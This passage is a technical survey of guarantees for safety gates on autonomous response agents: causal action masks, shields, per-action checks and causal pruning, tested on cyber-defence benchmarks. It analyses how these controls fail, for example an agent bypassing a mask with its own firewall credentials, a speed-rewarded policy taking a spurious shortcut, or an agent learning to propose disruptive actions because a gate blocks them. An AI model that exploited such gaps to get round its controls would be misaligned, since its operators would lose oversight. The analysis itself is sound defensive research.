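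The other trigger is the Explainability–Transparency Score, a weighted average of three numbers:

- clarity, which is higher when a few features account for the decision and small changes in the input do not alter the ranking of actions;
- completeness, which is higher when the system has met many similar situations;
- confidence, which is higher when the estimated value of the chosen action is stable and the two policies agree.

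Zhang and colleagues fit the weights to benchmark cases with known answers. In a new case, the score measures the system's own state, so it can be high even when both policies are wrong with high confidence.

The explanation score and both threshold tests should also come before the execution step. In the published procedure for live incidents, the system chooses an action, simulates or executes it, and only then computes the score and tests the thresholds, although elsewhere in the paper strong disagreement suspends execution. A system that followed the procedure literally could ask a person whether to isolate the server after the outage had begun.

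### No way back

If the transition graph is acyclic, an investigation never visits the same stage twice. With n stages, the agent therefore makes at most n − 1 moves, or three for the server. Zhang and colleagues point out that this also makes the system easier to verify, since there are fewer paths to examine.

The construction algorithm tests each pair of stages separately, so the graph of permitted transitions can contain loops even though the causal graph has none. If the ontology also accepted a move from containment back to evidence, that move would pass the causal test, because M and J have no parents, and would create a loop. The ontology therefore has to prevent loops. The live procedure also has a maximum number of steps, which would end the investigation even if there were a loop.

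Investigations often need to return to an earlier stage. NIST's 2012 incident-handling guide observed that during containment and recovery, work "often cycles back to detection and analysis", for example to see whether malware has infected more machines. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide, adds that recovery now often takes weeks or months rather than the day or two it once took. If an agent isolates the server and then suspects a second infection, no arrow lets it return to the evidence stage.

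C-MADF's formal definition also cannot represent a failed command. If an intruder has cut the link to the firewall, for example, an attempt to isolate the server leaves the investigation at the same stage. The definition gives positive probability only to moves along an arrow, and an acyclic graph has no arrow from a stage to itself.

One remedy is to treat each new suspicion as a new alert and start again. Another is to copy the stages for each round, giving first evidence, first containment, second evidence and so on. With copied stages, the agent can go back a limited number of times, and the investigation still has to end. For k rounds, the server's graph has 2k + 2 stages and an investigation takes at most 2k + 1 moves, so three rounds allow at most seven.

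### Checking each action as it comes

C-MADF sets its permissions before an incident begins. The alternative, which does not require a causal model either, is to check each action when the agent proposes it. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), for example, compiles an organisation's policy into questions, rules and executable checks. When a language-model agent proposes certain actions, code checks the recorded facts and a separate model answers questions about the conversation before the action goes ahead.

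*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), a conference paper released in October 2026, adds causal predictions to such a check. Its system, Causal Compose, is for agents that work across several modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. The system learns how each module responds to actions and which modules affect which others, and combines this into one causal model. The language model then proposes an action, and Causal Compose checks whether the action's prerequisites hold and predicts its effects in the same module and in others. If a prerequisite is missing or a predicted effect conflicts with what the agent needs, the agent must revise the action. Otherwise the agent executes it, and the system compares the result with the prediction and feeds the difference into the next step.

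For the server, such a check could depend on what the scan finds. If it finds no malware, the model predicts that isolating the server will cause an outage and prevent no data loss, so the check can reject an action that C-MADF's mask would permit. But no step in the loop requires a person, and an error in the learned structure leads directly to an error in the check. The check can miss a prerequisite if the graph lacks an arrow, or impose an irrelevant prerequisite if the graph contains a false one.

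Song and Cai prove a guarantee only against missing arrows. Their formal rule keeps an arrow after a single successful verification. With ten true arrows and a 40% chance of confirming a given arrow in each trial, 14 independent trials per arrow bring the chance of missing any of them below 4%. But the same rule also lets in false arrows, since an unrelated pair of modules with a 5% chance of appearing to match in each trial has a 51% chance of doing so at least once in 14 trials. In their own end-to-end test on 140 recorded runs, the method recovered the structure perfectly.

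The main results are the percentages of tasks that agents completed in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and in the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

| World model | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Predictions from recorded sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Causal model without interventions | – | 23.8 | 13.7 |
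| True causal structure supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Causal Compose did best in all three, but using a causal model did not always improve results. The version without interventions did worse than having no world model. In ALFWorld, agents with the true structure barely beat agents with no world model, so the remaining difficulty lay in using the information. Song and Cai advise reading these figures as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. Causal Compose led the best version with hand-written annotations by four points in ALFWorld, a gap that chance could easily produce with 134 tasks. Task completion is also an indirect measure of safety, since it does not count the harmful actions that the check prevented.

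Presentation made a large difference. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true causal structure, and from 45% to 60% for those with a learned one. Immediate feedback raised success from 45% to 55%.

The causal model's advantage in prediction was greatest when hidden confounding was strong. In a simulation, Song and Cai increased the influence of an unrecorded common cause from zero to its maximum. The mean squared error of the model trained on recorded sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04. In another simulation, they made the recorded action a better indicator of the hidden cause, and the causal model's advantage fell by almost half. Operators might narrow the gap by recording why they isolated each machine, because their logs would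 contain some of the information the causal model has to supply.

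## What a limit on transitions guarantees

An action mask can provide a strong guarantee even if the causal graph behind it is wrong. The guarantee rests on three conditions:

- The code that applies the mask works correctly, and neither the agent nor an intruder can alter it.
- Every actuator (any component that carries out a command, such as the firewall's control interface) accepts commands only from that code.
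- The same code keeps the record of the current stage, and changes it only along an arrow of the transition graph.

Under these conditions, for any policy and any input, every executed action is in A(s), where s is the recorded state. This follows because the code passes on an action only if it is in A(s), and nothing else can reach an actuator.

This extends by induction from single actions to whole investigations. The server agent starts at the alert stage. If the stages recorded so far follow the arrows of the transition graph, the next one does too, because the next executed action is in A(s). The next recorded stage is therefore either one arrow further on or, if the command failed, the same stage again. So every run follows the arrows, however long it is. Every path from alert to containment in the server's graph passes through the evidence stage, so no run reaches containment without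 first going through that stage.

This argument involves no causes or probabilities. It holds whether the policy is untrained, retrained any amount, or replaced by an intruder, and even if the network has changed completely since the system was built. It would also hold for a transition graph drawn by hand.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same kind of induction over execution steps for Agent-C, a system that restricts the tool calls of language-model agents. Agent-C's rules can refer only to the outputs of earlier calls, so a rule could require a scan result before isolation but not that the isolation will work.

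These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Zhang and colleagues' threat model assumes that an intruder cannot alter C-MADF's code, settings or secure channels. An agent that also holds an administrator password for the firewall can bypass the mask. In C-MADF, the mask limits what the two policies may propose, but a later step chooses the action to execute. That step must also stay within A(s), so repeating the check immediately before execution would be safer. The guarantee does not cover C-MADF's soft limits, which the agent can cross.

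Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers the recorded stages, not the actual state of the server. If a scan returns a wrong result, or an intruder falsifies it, the code will still record that the agent has gathered evidence. The agent can then isolate a healthy server after following the correct sequence of stages. If the firewall wrongly reports success, the record can also read "containment" while data is still leaving. Similarly, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a check on actions can keep a drone out of any state marked as a collision, but cannot ensure that its vision system recognises an obstacle.

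### Counting invalid moves

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 is an attempt to relate the agent's moves to the world. They suppose that there is a true set of valid transitions between stages, and call a transition spurious if the learned graph contains it but the true set does not. If the probability of using a spurious transition is at most ρ at every step, then

expected number of invalid moves in T steps ≤ ρT.

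To prove this, let N be 1 if a step is an invalid move and 0 otherwise. The mask confines the agent to the learned graph, so an invalid move must be a spurious transition, and the expected value of N at each step is at most ρ. Expected values add even when the steps depend on one another, so the expected number of invalid moves in T steps is at most ρT.

Mathematically, the proof uses only that rule, the linearity of expectation. The theorem's usefulness depends on ρ, which Zhang and colleagues assume. They also assume limits on the share of wrong arrows in the causal graph and on the share of state–action pairs these errors affect. Neither limit determines ρ, because ρ also depends on how often the policy uses the wrong arrows.

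If an agent uses a spurious arrow with probability 0.01 at each step in an acyclic graph that allows at most twenty steps, the theorem gives at most 0.2 expected invalid moves per incident, or 200 in a thousand incidents. Suppose the graph has 21 stages, with an arrow from each stage to every later one, and only one of its 210 arrows (less than 0.5%) is spurious, a shortcut from alert straight to containment. A policy rewarded for speed may take that shortcut in every incident. If it does, the probability of a spurious transition at the first step is 1, so ρ has to be 1, and the theorem's limit becomes twenty invalid moves in twenty steps, which rules out nothing. The policy actually makes one invalid move per incident, but that move is the isolation without evidence that the design was meant to prevent.

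C-MADF's Blue-Team policy pays a small penalty for each step, which favours shortcuts, although its large reward still depends on gathering the evidence first.

An acyclic graph does allow a limit that holds for every policy. A run can use each arrow at most once, so a graph with k spurious arrows permits at most k invalid moves per incident. A team would need to know k to use this limit. It could instead estimate ρ by asking experts to judge the transitions in a set of test incidents. That estimate would apply only to the policy tested, and retraining the policy could change ρ.

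### Missing arrows

Theorem 1 counts only moves that the agent should not have made, not the needed moves that a missing arrow prevents. A transition graph with no arrows has ρ = 0 and no invalid moves, but an agent restricted to it can never respond to anything.

If the arrow from evidence to containment is missing, the server agent can only follow the rule of never isolating the server, by far the most expensive of the four compared earlier.

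Missing moves can also undermine a safety proof. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes "stuck" states, which are themselves safe but leave the agent no permitted safe action. No lower limit on safety can be proved from such a state, so the paper's proof for the whole system assumes that stuck states do not occur.

The software still has to do something when it has no permitted action. The mask that Huang and Ontañón described would fail in this case because it gives every forbidden action the same large negative score, so the softmax function makes them all equally likely. A designer therefore needs an explicit fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. For a server, waiting risks losing data and isolating it causes an outage, so the natural fallback is to call a person.

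### Why any gate reduces false positives

Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns disruptive false positives, such as isolating a server that has no malware. It compares a baseline rule with a gated version, which takes a disruptive action only if the baseline would take it and the gate is open. The gated rule therefore cannot have a higher rate of disruptive false positives than the baseline. If the gate blocks the baseline's disruptive action in a share ε of benign cases, the false-positive rate falls by at least ε.

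The proof does not require the gate to be any good. Suppose that the baseline is the operators' rule of isolating the server whenever traffic is heavy. All the gates below satisfy the proposition, including a coin flip and a gate that never opens. (The costs again count one data loss as a thousand outages.)

| Gate | Isolations when there is no malware | Data loss | Average cost, in outages |
|---|---|---|---|
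| None | 10% | 0 | 0.109 |
| Opens on a coin flip | 5% | 0.5% | 5.055 |
| Never opens | 0 | 1% | 10.000 |
| Opens if no backup is running | 0 | 0.1% | 1.009 |
| Opens if an error-free scan finds malware | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

Only the error-free scan improves on having no gate. The others reduce false positives but miss some attacks as a result, and the proposition does not count those misses.

A team can measure the reduction in mistaken isolations using a standard statistical bound that Zhang and colleagues give for independent benign cases. If the gate blocks 100 mistaken isolations in 1,000 such cases, the true reduction is at least 5.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. But someone has to establish that the cases are benign, and the figure doesn't measure missed attacks.

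The proposition also holds the baseline fixed, but an agent trained behind a gate can learn a different policy from one trained without a gate. If the agent learns to propose isolation more freely because the gate usually blocks those proposals, the agent and gate together could cause more false positives than the agent trained without one. Zhang and colleagues call the proposition a "sanity guarantee" and write that it does not establish robustness in the worst case, when an opponent has manipulated the telemetry or the causal model is wrong.

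### Checking the transition graph

Formal verification, in its strict sense, means proving that a property holds in every possible run of a system. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis "verification-aligned" and state that they have not produced such a proof. They sketch how formal verification could work with model checking, in which a program examines all the states that a finite model can reach.

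A program can easily check the order of stages. To test whether the evidence stage always comes before containment, it deletes the evidence stage and searches for a path from alert to containment. If there is none, the property holds. The search examines each arrow at most once, so it stays fast even when there are many paths. The 21-stage graph above has 524,288 paths from the first stage to the last but only 210 arrows.

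Zhang and colleagues' example property is harder to check. It requires the system to eventually escalate to a person whenever the two policies disagree strongly. Disagreement depends on the outputs of two neural networks, so a team would have to reduce those outputs to a finite set of levels and repeat the check after each retraining.

The property is also weaker than it looks, because "eventually" allows the agent to isolate the server first and consult a person afterwards. C-MADF's published procedure for live incidents permits that order. It would be more useful to require that, after a strong disagreement, the agent take no disruptive action until a person has decided.

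Zhang and colleagues also point out that such checks depend on the learned causal model being correct and cover only the model of the investigation, not the network itself.

### Shields that look ahead

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Its designers compute it from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions, as an action mask does, or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. The second kind of shield has to stay in place after training, because the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions.

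C-MADF's construction algorithm tests each move on its own, whereas a shield takes account of everything that could follow. The shield's computation models the agent and its environment as players in a game. It marks the unsafe states, then works backwards, marking every state from which the environment could force the agent into a marked state. The states left unmarked form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if it leads to the winning region however the environment responds.

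Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank would not overflow immediately, but six more litres could flow in before the valve can close, so an overflow might soon be unavoidable.

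The proof is also by induction. The agent starts in the winning region and each permitted action keeps it there, so it never enters an unsafe state. Each state in the region has at least one permitted action, so the agent never runs out of them. C-MADF's algorithm has no step that ensures a permitted action is always available. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

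The result is about the actual water level, not just a record, but it requires the model to allow for everything the real tank can do. The model can be coarse, with ranges for the flows and no probabilities. A violation can occur only after the tank does something the model ruled out. A causal graph with a missing arrow would not meet this requirement, because it rules out an effect that can happen.

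An absolute shield might not exist for the server agent. If the scan can be wrong in either direction, malware may be present or absent after any result. Isolating the server could cause a needless outage, and leaving it connected could lose data. A requirement that forbids both outcomes leaves no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues advise relaxing the requirement in such cases, usually by accepting a small probability of harm.

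Shields that tolerate some risk can also improve results. In one simulation, a drone had to deliver a package in wind without hitting a building. Agents whose shields tolerated a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps learned faster and earned more reward than both agents without shields and agents whose shields tolerated no risk.

### A limit on total risk

Limiting a probability is harder than forbidding a state. The usual probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk within the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the limit on the total risk is 10%. Taking the risky action once stays within the limit, but the shield doesn't count past risks, so it permits the risky action at every step. An agent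 that takes it four times has a 34% chance of disaster.

Even a shield that remembers past risks cannot both enforce a limit on the probability of disaster and leave every safe policy alone. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can do both. In their example, the agent has an equal chance of reaching either of two states, it can choose a harmless or a fatal action in each, and the limit is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, while a policy that chooses it in both always ends in disaster. A shield that receives only the agent's history and current choice cannot tell these policies apart, because they differ in what the agent would have done in the other state.

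*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a shield that requires more information. The agent must divide a risk budget among the possible next states before it learns which one it will reach. In the two-state example, it could allot a risk of 1 to one state and 0 to the other, for an average of 50%. The shield then blocks the fatal action in the state with no budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield admits is safe and, under mild conditions, that the shield admits every safe policy. A company would need something like this budget to limit outages to at most 5% of occasions. C-MADF's transition graph can't include one, because its permissions depend only on the stage.

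### Shields built from uncertain models

These results take the model as given, but an agent's designers usually have to estimate it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use sampled data to find a range for each unknown transition probability, then compute a shield that is safe for every combination of values in those ranges. If the ranges contain the true values with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee also holds with 95% confidence. In their experiments, shields built from single best estimates sometimes broke the safety limit.

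*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the ranges while the agent is learning. Suppose an action has between a 10% and 30% probability of leading to an unsafe state, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and permits it. However, a cautious shield can block so many actions that the agent can't collect the data that would narrow the range.

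Brorholt and colleagues assume they know which transitions are possible and estimate only the probabilities. C-MADF has to learn part of what they take as given. The difference matters because their method divides probability only among the transitions in the supplied graph, so more data would improve those estimates but would not add a transition that the graph is missing.

Other shields learn to predict the environment's next state, and their guarantees also assume that the prediction error is limited. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) bounds the average rate of safety costs if the prediction error stays within a stated margin with high probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes that the environment responds smoothly to actions, that the model's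 uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, and that a bell-shaped approximation of the uncertainty is accurate enough.

These assumptions resemble the assumed ρ in C-MADF, but they are easier to test. A team can measure the error in a predicted next state by comparing it with the state that follows, but has no such observation to show whether a move from one investigation stage to another was causally valid.

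Accounting for differences between the recorded state and the true one requires a different kind of model. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) assume that the designer knows how the system behaves but not how often its sensors are wrong. They use labelled examples to estimate a range for each error rate. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over the true state that is consistent with those ranges and the observations so far. It permits an action only if the probability that the action is safe reaches a threshold under all of these distributions.

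Suppose isolating the server is justified only if malware is present, and the probability threshold is 50%. Heavy traffic alone gives a 9.2% probability of malware. Suppose also that we estimate, from tests on machines of known condition, that the scan detects 90% of malware and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean servers. A positive scan then raises the probability of malware to 65%, which would permit isolation. But if the tests only narrow the detection rate to between 80% and 95% and the false alarm rate to between 2% and 10%, the probability could be anywhere from 45% to 83%. Because the low end of that range is below the threshold, the shield blocks isolation until the agent has more evidence.

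Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. It still holds if the agent's policy changes, because the ranges describe how the sensors respond to each true state, not how often the agent visits that state. But it can fail if the sensors become less accurate. The shield also takes a lot of computation, and the version with a proof was practical only for the smaller of their models. A faster version that uses sampling could handle larger ones, but Scarbro and Mangal do not claim the same guarantee for it.

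## Which actions a causal graph proves useless

The shields above rely on a model of what each action might lead to. A causal graph alone, without equations or probabilities, can prove that some actions are not worth considering. The simplest case is an intervention on a variable with no directed path to the outcome. Since an intervention affects only the variable's descendants, it cannot change the outcome, whatever the equations are. In the server model, taking the service down by some other means, do(O=1), cannot prevent data loss, because no arrow leaves O.

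Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), extends this to several interventions at once. Suppose the agent already sets some variables W, and every directed path from Z to the outcome Y passes through W. Rule 3 then gives

P(y | do(w), do(z)) = P(y | do(w)).

Setting Z as well achieves nothing. This is why cancelling the backup achieved nothing in the earlier example once the agent had fixed I. The full rule also covers probabilities that depend on what the agent has observed.

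These proofs depend on missing arrows, and they can be wrong if the graph is too small. In a graph of the server alone, a malware scan would look useless, since scanning changes neither the malware nor the traffic. A scan is useful because later decisions use its result, so the graph has to include those decisions before anyone uses it to rule out a way of collecting evidence.

### Possibly optimal sets

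*Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) turned this idea into a complete method for pruning actions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and tries to find the action with the highest average reward. Here, each action fixes the values of some group of variables, possibly none. The agent knows the causal graph but not the equations or the probabilities.

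They define two kinds of set:

- A **minimal intervention set** contains nothing redundant. No smaller part of it, set to the same values, gives the same average reward in every SCM with that graph.
- A **possibly optimal minimal intervention set**, or POMIS, is a minimal set that could be the best choice. In at least one SCM with that graph, its best setting earns strictly more than the best setting of any other minimal set.

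The server gives a small example with an unobserved confounder. Suppose nobody can see or remove the malware (M), and the agent can start or cancel backups (J) and isolate the server or keep it connected (I). If the agent doesn't set I, the human operators decide it as before. Traffic is only an intermediate variable, so we can substitute its equation into the operators' rule, which becomes I = M or J. Let the outcome Y be 1 if the server is isolated when it has malware and connected when it doesn't. The graph is J → I → Y, with malware as a hidden common cause of I and Y.

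The algorithm starts from the outcome, Y, and builds a group of variables that Lee and Bareinboim call a territory. It uses only Y and its ancestors. It adds any variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the territory, then adds the descendants of the new members, and repeats until nothing changes. Here it adds I because the malware is a hidden cause of both I and Y. The only descendant of I is Y, so the territory is {I, Y}. The territory's border is the set of its members' parents that lie outside it, which here is {J}. The border is always a POMIS.

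The algorithm then looks for other POMISs by intervening inside the territory. It cuts every connection into I, including the one from the malware, and starts again. Nothing now shares a hidden cause with Y, so the territory is just {Y} and the border is {I}, which is a second POMIS. The algorithm stops there because it has no interventions left to try. Lee and Bareinboim prove that it returns every POMIS and nothing else.

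| Set | Best result in the server model | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% right | No | Choosing J is never worse |
| {J} | 100% right, with J = 0 | Yes | It is the best choice in this model |
| {I} | 99% right, with I = 0 | Yes | It is the best choice in some other model |
| {J, I} | 99% right, with I = 0 | No | Once I is set, J has no effect |

The empty set is useless because doing nothing gives an average of the results with and without a backup, which cannot exceed the better of the two. This argument works only because J shares no hidden cause with the outcome.

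Cancelling backups does best in this model because the operators then isolate the server exactly when it has malware. An agent that sets I loses the information in the operators' decisions. But the graph cannot show whether that information is useful. Suppose instead that malware silences the operators' alarm, so that they isolate the server only when a backup is running without malware (I = J and not M), and that the outcome is simply avoiding data loss. The graph is the same, but now only do(I=1) always prevents the loss. The graph alone therefore cannot rule out intervening on either {J} or {I}.

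If no hidden variable affects both the outcome and one of its ancestors, and the agent can set every variable except the outcome, the graph rules out every intervention except setting all of the outcome's parents. Any other intervention leaves some parents to vary, and its result is an average over their values, so fixing all the parents at their best values does at least as well. In the server model, this would mean setting both M and I by removing the malware and leaving the server connected. A response agent seldom has that much control. In a second report later in 2018, Lee and Bareinboim therefore extended the method to graphs in which some variables cannot be set.

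Pruning happens before the agent has tried anything, and according to Park and Lee, it keeps at least one optimal action in every SCM that fits the graph. This guarantee depends on the graph being correct. According to *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024), an agent that misses a POMIS because of an error in the graph can suffer linear regret, meaning its average loss per trial never shrinks to zero.

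The guarantee also covers only fixed settings. A conditional intervention, such as isolating a machine if the scan finds malware, can do better than every fixed setting. Conditional interventions have their own search space, which is the subject of *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025).

Pruning can greatly reduce the reward an agent loses while learning. Lee and Bareinboim simulated a graph of the same shape as the server's, where pruning cuts nine possible actions to four. After 1,000 trials, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action was 16.1 with pruning and 42.9 without. An agent that always set both variables lost 272.1 and never found the best action, which was to set only the first variable. On a larger graph, pruning cut 243 actions to 16, and the loss over 10,000 trials fell from 1,469 to 91.

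### Pruning a cyber-defence planner

*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) applies this pruning to CAGE-2, then the most popular benchmark for autonomous cyber defence. In the benchmark, an attacker breaks into a simulated company network and tries to reach a server in the network's operational zone and stop its service. The defender sees network activity but not which machines the attacker controls.

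In the SCM, each machine has a variable that records whether it is unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under the attacker's full control ("root"). Other variables record whether its service is running and which decoy services are active. The attacker's next action depends on its strategy and the state of the machines. A machine's next state depends on its current state, that action, the decoys and chance. The activity the defender sees depends on the attacker, the number of clients and random noise. The model has a separate copy of every variable for each time step, so its graph has no loops.

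The defender can do nothing or choose one of four interventions on a machine:

| Command | What it sets |
|---|---|
| Analyse | The observed activity, to the true state of the machine |
| Start a decoy | That decoy, to active |
| Remove malware | The machine's state, from compromised back to scanned |
| Restore | The machine's state, from compromised or root back to scanned, and all decoys to inactive |

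Hammar and colleagues prove that observation alone cannot reveal the effects of these interventions. They construct two models of a single machine that look the same to the defender because, in both, the attacker always has full control and the service always runs. The defender earns a reward of 1 while the attacker has control in the first model, and while the service runs in the second. Resetting the machine to its scanned state therefore yields a reward of 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. The example is artificial, since the models differ only in the reward, which a company would normally know. Hammar and colleagues conclude that a defender needs either the full model or controlled experiments, and they give their planner a simulator.

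The planner, C-POMCP, chooses each action by tree search. It samples possible network states that fit the observations so far, then builds a tree of future actions and observations, leaving out the actions that pruning rejects. It runs simulations through the tree and takes the action with the best average result. Pruning rejects analysing a machine in the last step, for example. No later decision can use the result, so no causal path leads from the analysis to the total reward.

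For a sequence of decisions, Hammar and colleagues define a POMIS by comparing optimal strategies, and state that finding all such sets exactly is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, a class that includes all of NP. Their proof assumes that finding the sets requires comparing the strategies directly. Lee and Bareinboim's graphical test avoids such comparisons for a single decision, and the proof does not rule out a similar shortcut for sequences.

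C-POMCP therefore approximates the graph. It keeps only two consecutive time steps, removes any variable whose value the sampled states already determine, and adds a node for the total reward. It assumes that a simple base strategy makes all later decisions, then runs Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm on this smaller graph. The result is exact if the base strategy is optimal.

In CAGE-2 this removes three kinds of action: starting a decoy that is already running, cleaning or restoring a machine the planner estimates to be clean, and analysing or adding decoys to a machine it estimates to be compromised. A person could have written these rules by hand. The last two depend on the planner's estimates as well as the graph. If every sampled state wrongly shows a machine as clean, the planner cannot restore it until the sample changes.

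The pruning shrank the search tree by 90–95%. The table gives average total rewards over 100 steps, where zero is perfect. CARDIFF-PPO, which was the best method on the public leaderboard, learns its policy in advance. POMCP is the same kind of tree search as C-POMCP, without the causal pruning.

| Method | Training | Time per decision | Attacker heads for the target | Attacker explores first | Heads for the target, network layout varies |
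|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF-PPO | 2,000 minutes | 0.0001 s | −13.69 | −17.16 | −429 |
| POMCP | None | 30 s | −29.51 | −44.27 | −29.51 |
| C-POMCP | None | 30 s | −13.32 | −16.05 | −13.32 |

The comparison with POMCP is the best evidence that pruning helps. With 0.05 seconds per decision, C-POMCP scored −25.05 against the first attacker, better than POMCP did with 30 seconds. C-POMCP's lead over CARDIFF-PPO on the standard network is small, and Hammar and colleagues note that not all their differences are statistically significant. When the layout varied, CARDIFF-PPO's performance collapsed, but POMCP, which has no causal graph, was unaffected. C-POMCP's advantage over CARDIFF-PPO on varied layouts therefore seems to come from planning afresh with a simulator, not from the causal graph.

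Hammar and colleagues also report that C-POMCP used about a hundredth of CARDIFF-PPO's computing time. CARDIFF-PPO's total includes a long training run, which C-POMCP doesn't need. But C-POMCP searches for 30 seconds before each decision, so a 100-step incident takes 50 minutes of search. After 40 such incidents, C-POMCP has used as much time as CARDIFF-PPO's training.

C-POMCP's convergence theorem guarantees convergence to an optimal action only with unlimited search time, unlimited samples, and exact pruning. The tested version met none of these conditions.

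### Later results on the benchmark

Le and Stadler (2025) have since reported better scores without causal pruning in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*. Their method combined a similar sample of possible states with a policy trained in advance. It scored −12.82 against the attacker that heads for the target and −11.56 against the one that explores first. They did not test it alongside C-POMCP, whose best reported score against the exploring attacker was −15.87. A good estimate of the hidden state may therefore matter as much as a smaller set of actions. Le and Stadler wrote that they were developing a new causal model of CAGE-2 to reduce the search further.

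Researchers still use CAGE-2. *Ask the Expert* (2026), for instance, uses it to test reinforcement learning guided by a language model. Others have moved to a larger successor, CAGE-4, in which several defending agents work together. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that the CAGE-4 simulator silently discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy with the previous one. If the discarded command was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point from the team's score.

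KEEP, one of the two leading defenders, normally checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, KEEP's loss rose from about 190 points per episode to about 290. Commands sent to a busy agent fail, but a causal graph that shows a path from "restore" to the outcome would not mark them as useless. Rice and colleagues know of no production system whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, so the evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

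### Useful actions can still be harmful

Pruning preserves the best achievable reward, so it makes an agent safe only to the extent that the reward includes every harm that matters. Suppose the server agent's reward counts only data loss. The algorithm first discards everything that is not an ancestor of the outcome, including the outage variable. It again keeps the sets {J} and {I}.

| Action | Data loss | Outage | Kept? |
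|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the operators to decide | 0 | 10.9% | No |
| Cancel backups | 0 | 1% | Yes |
| Always isolate | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| Never isolate | 1% | 0 | Yes |

Pruning discards the operators' old practice and keeps permanent isolation, although both prevent all data loss and isolation causes nine times as many outages.

This holds beyond the example. Lee and Bareinboim show that the set of the outcome's parents is always a POMIS, so the algorithm never removes the most direct way of influencing the outcome. It also keeps or discards whole sets of variables, with every value they can take, so if "keep the server connected" stays on the list, "isolate the server" stays too.

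Subtracting a penalty for outages from the reward would not remove isolation either. The graph would still run from J to I to the reward, with malware as a hidden common cause, so the algorithm would return the same two sets. The penalty can change which of the remaining actions the agent learns to prefer. CAGE-2 penalizes disruption this way. The agent loses one point for restoring a machine, which interrupts that machine's service, and ten points for each step in which the attacker interrupts the key server.

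### Several outcomes at once

A designer can instead treat data loss and outages as separate rewards. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) shows which sets to keep in that case, using Pareto optimality. A choice is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The method keeps a set if, in some SCM with the given graph, the set offers a combination of rewards that no other set can match on every reward.

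If no reward shares a hidden cause with any of its ancestors and no reward directly affects another, the only set to keep is the union of the rewards' parents. With hidden causes, the algorithm repeatedly removes the ancestors that share a hidden cause with a reward, redraws the arrows around them, and takes the rewards' parents in the remaining graph. As before, it also repeats this after cutting the arrows into different variables.

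For the server, adding outages as a second reward leaves the list unchanged at {J} and {I}. The list changes if the agent can also switch on a standby server, B, which keeps users connected during an isolation but has no effect on data loss. If avoiding data loss were the only reward, pruning would discard B because the agent would have no reason to set it. With both rewards, the algorithm keeps {J, B} and {I, B}. It drops {I} without B because leaving B to chance cannot improve on choosing its better setting.

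With the second reward, the agent therefore keeps an action that could prevent the outage and that single-reward pruning would have removed. But it may still isolate the server while the standby is off, because every combination of values for {I, B} remains available.

Elahi and colleagues also correct a 2025 rule by Bhatija and colleagues that was meant to keep exactly the sets that could be Pareto-optimal. They give graphs where it also keeps sets that can never be Pareto-optimal, such as the empty set. The agent would still have its best options, but it would waste trials on the extra sets.

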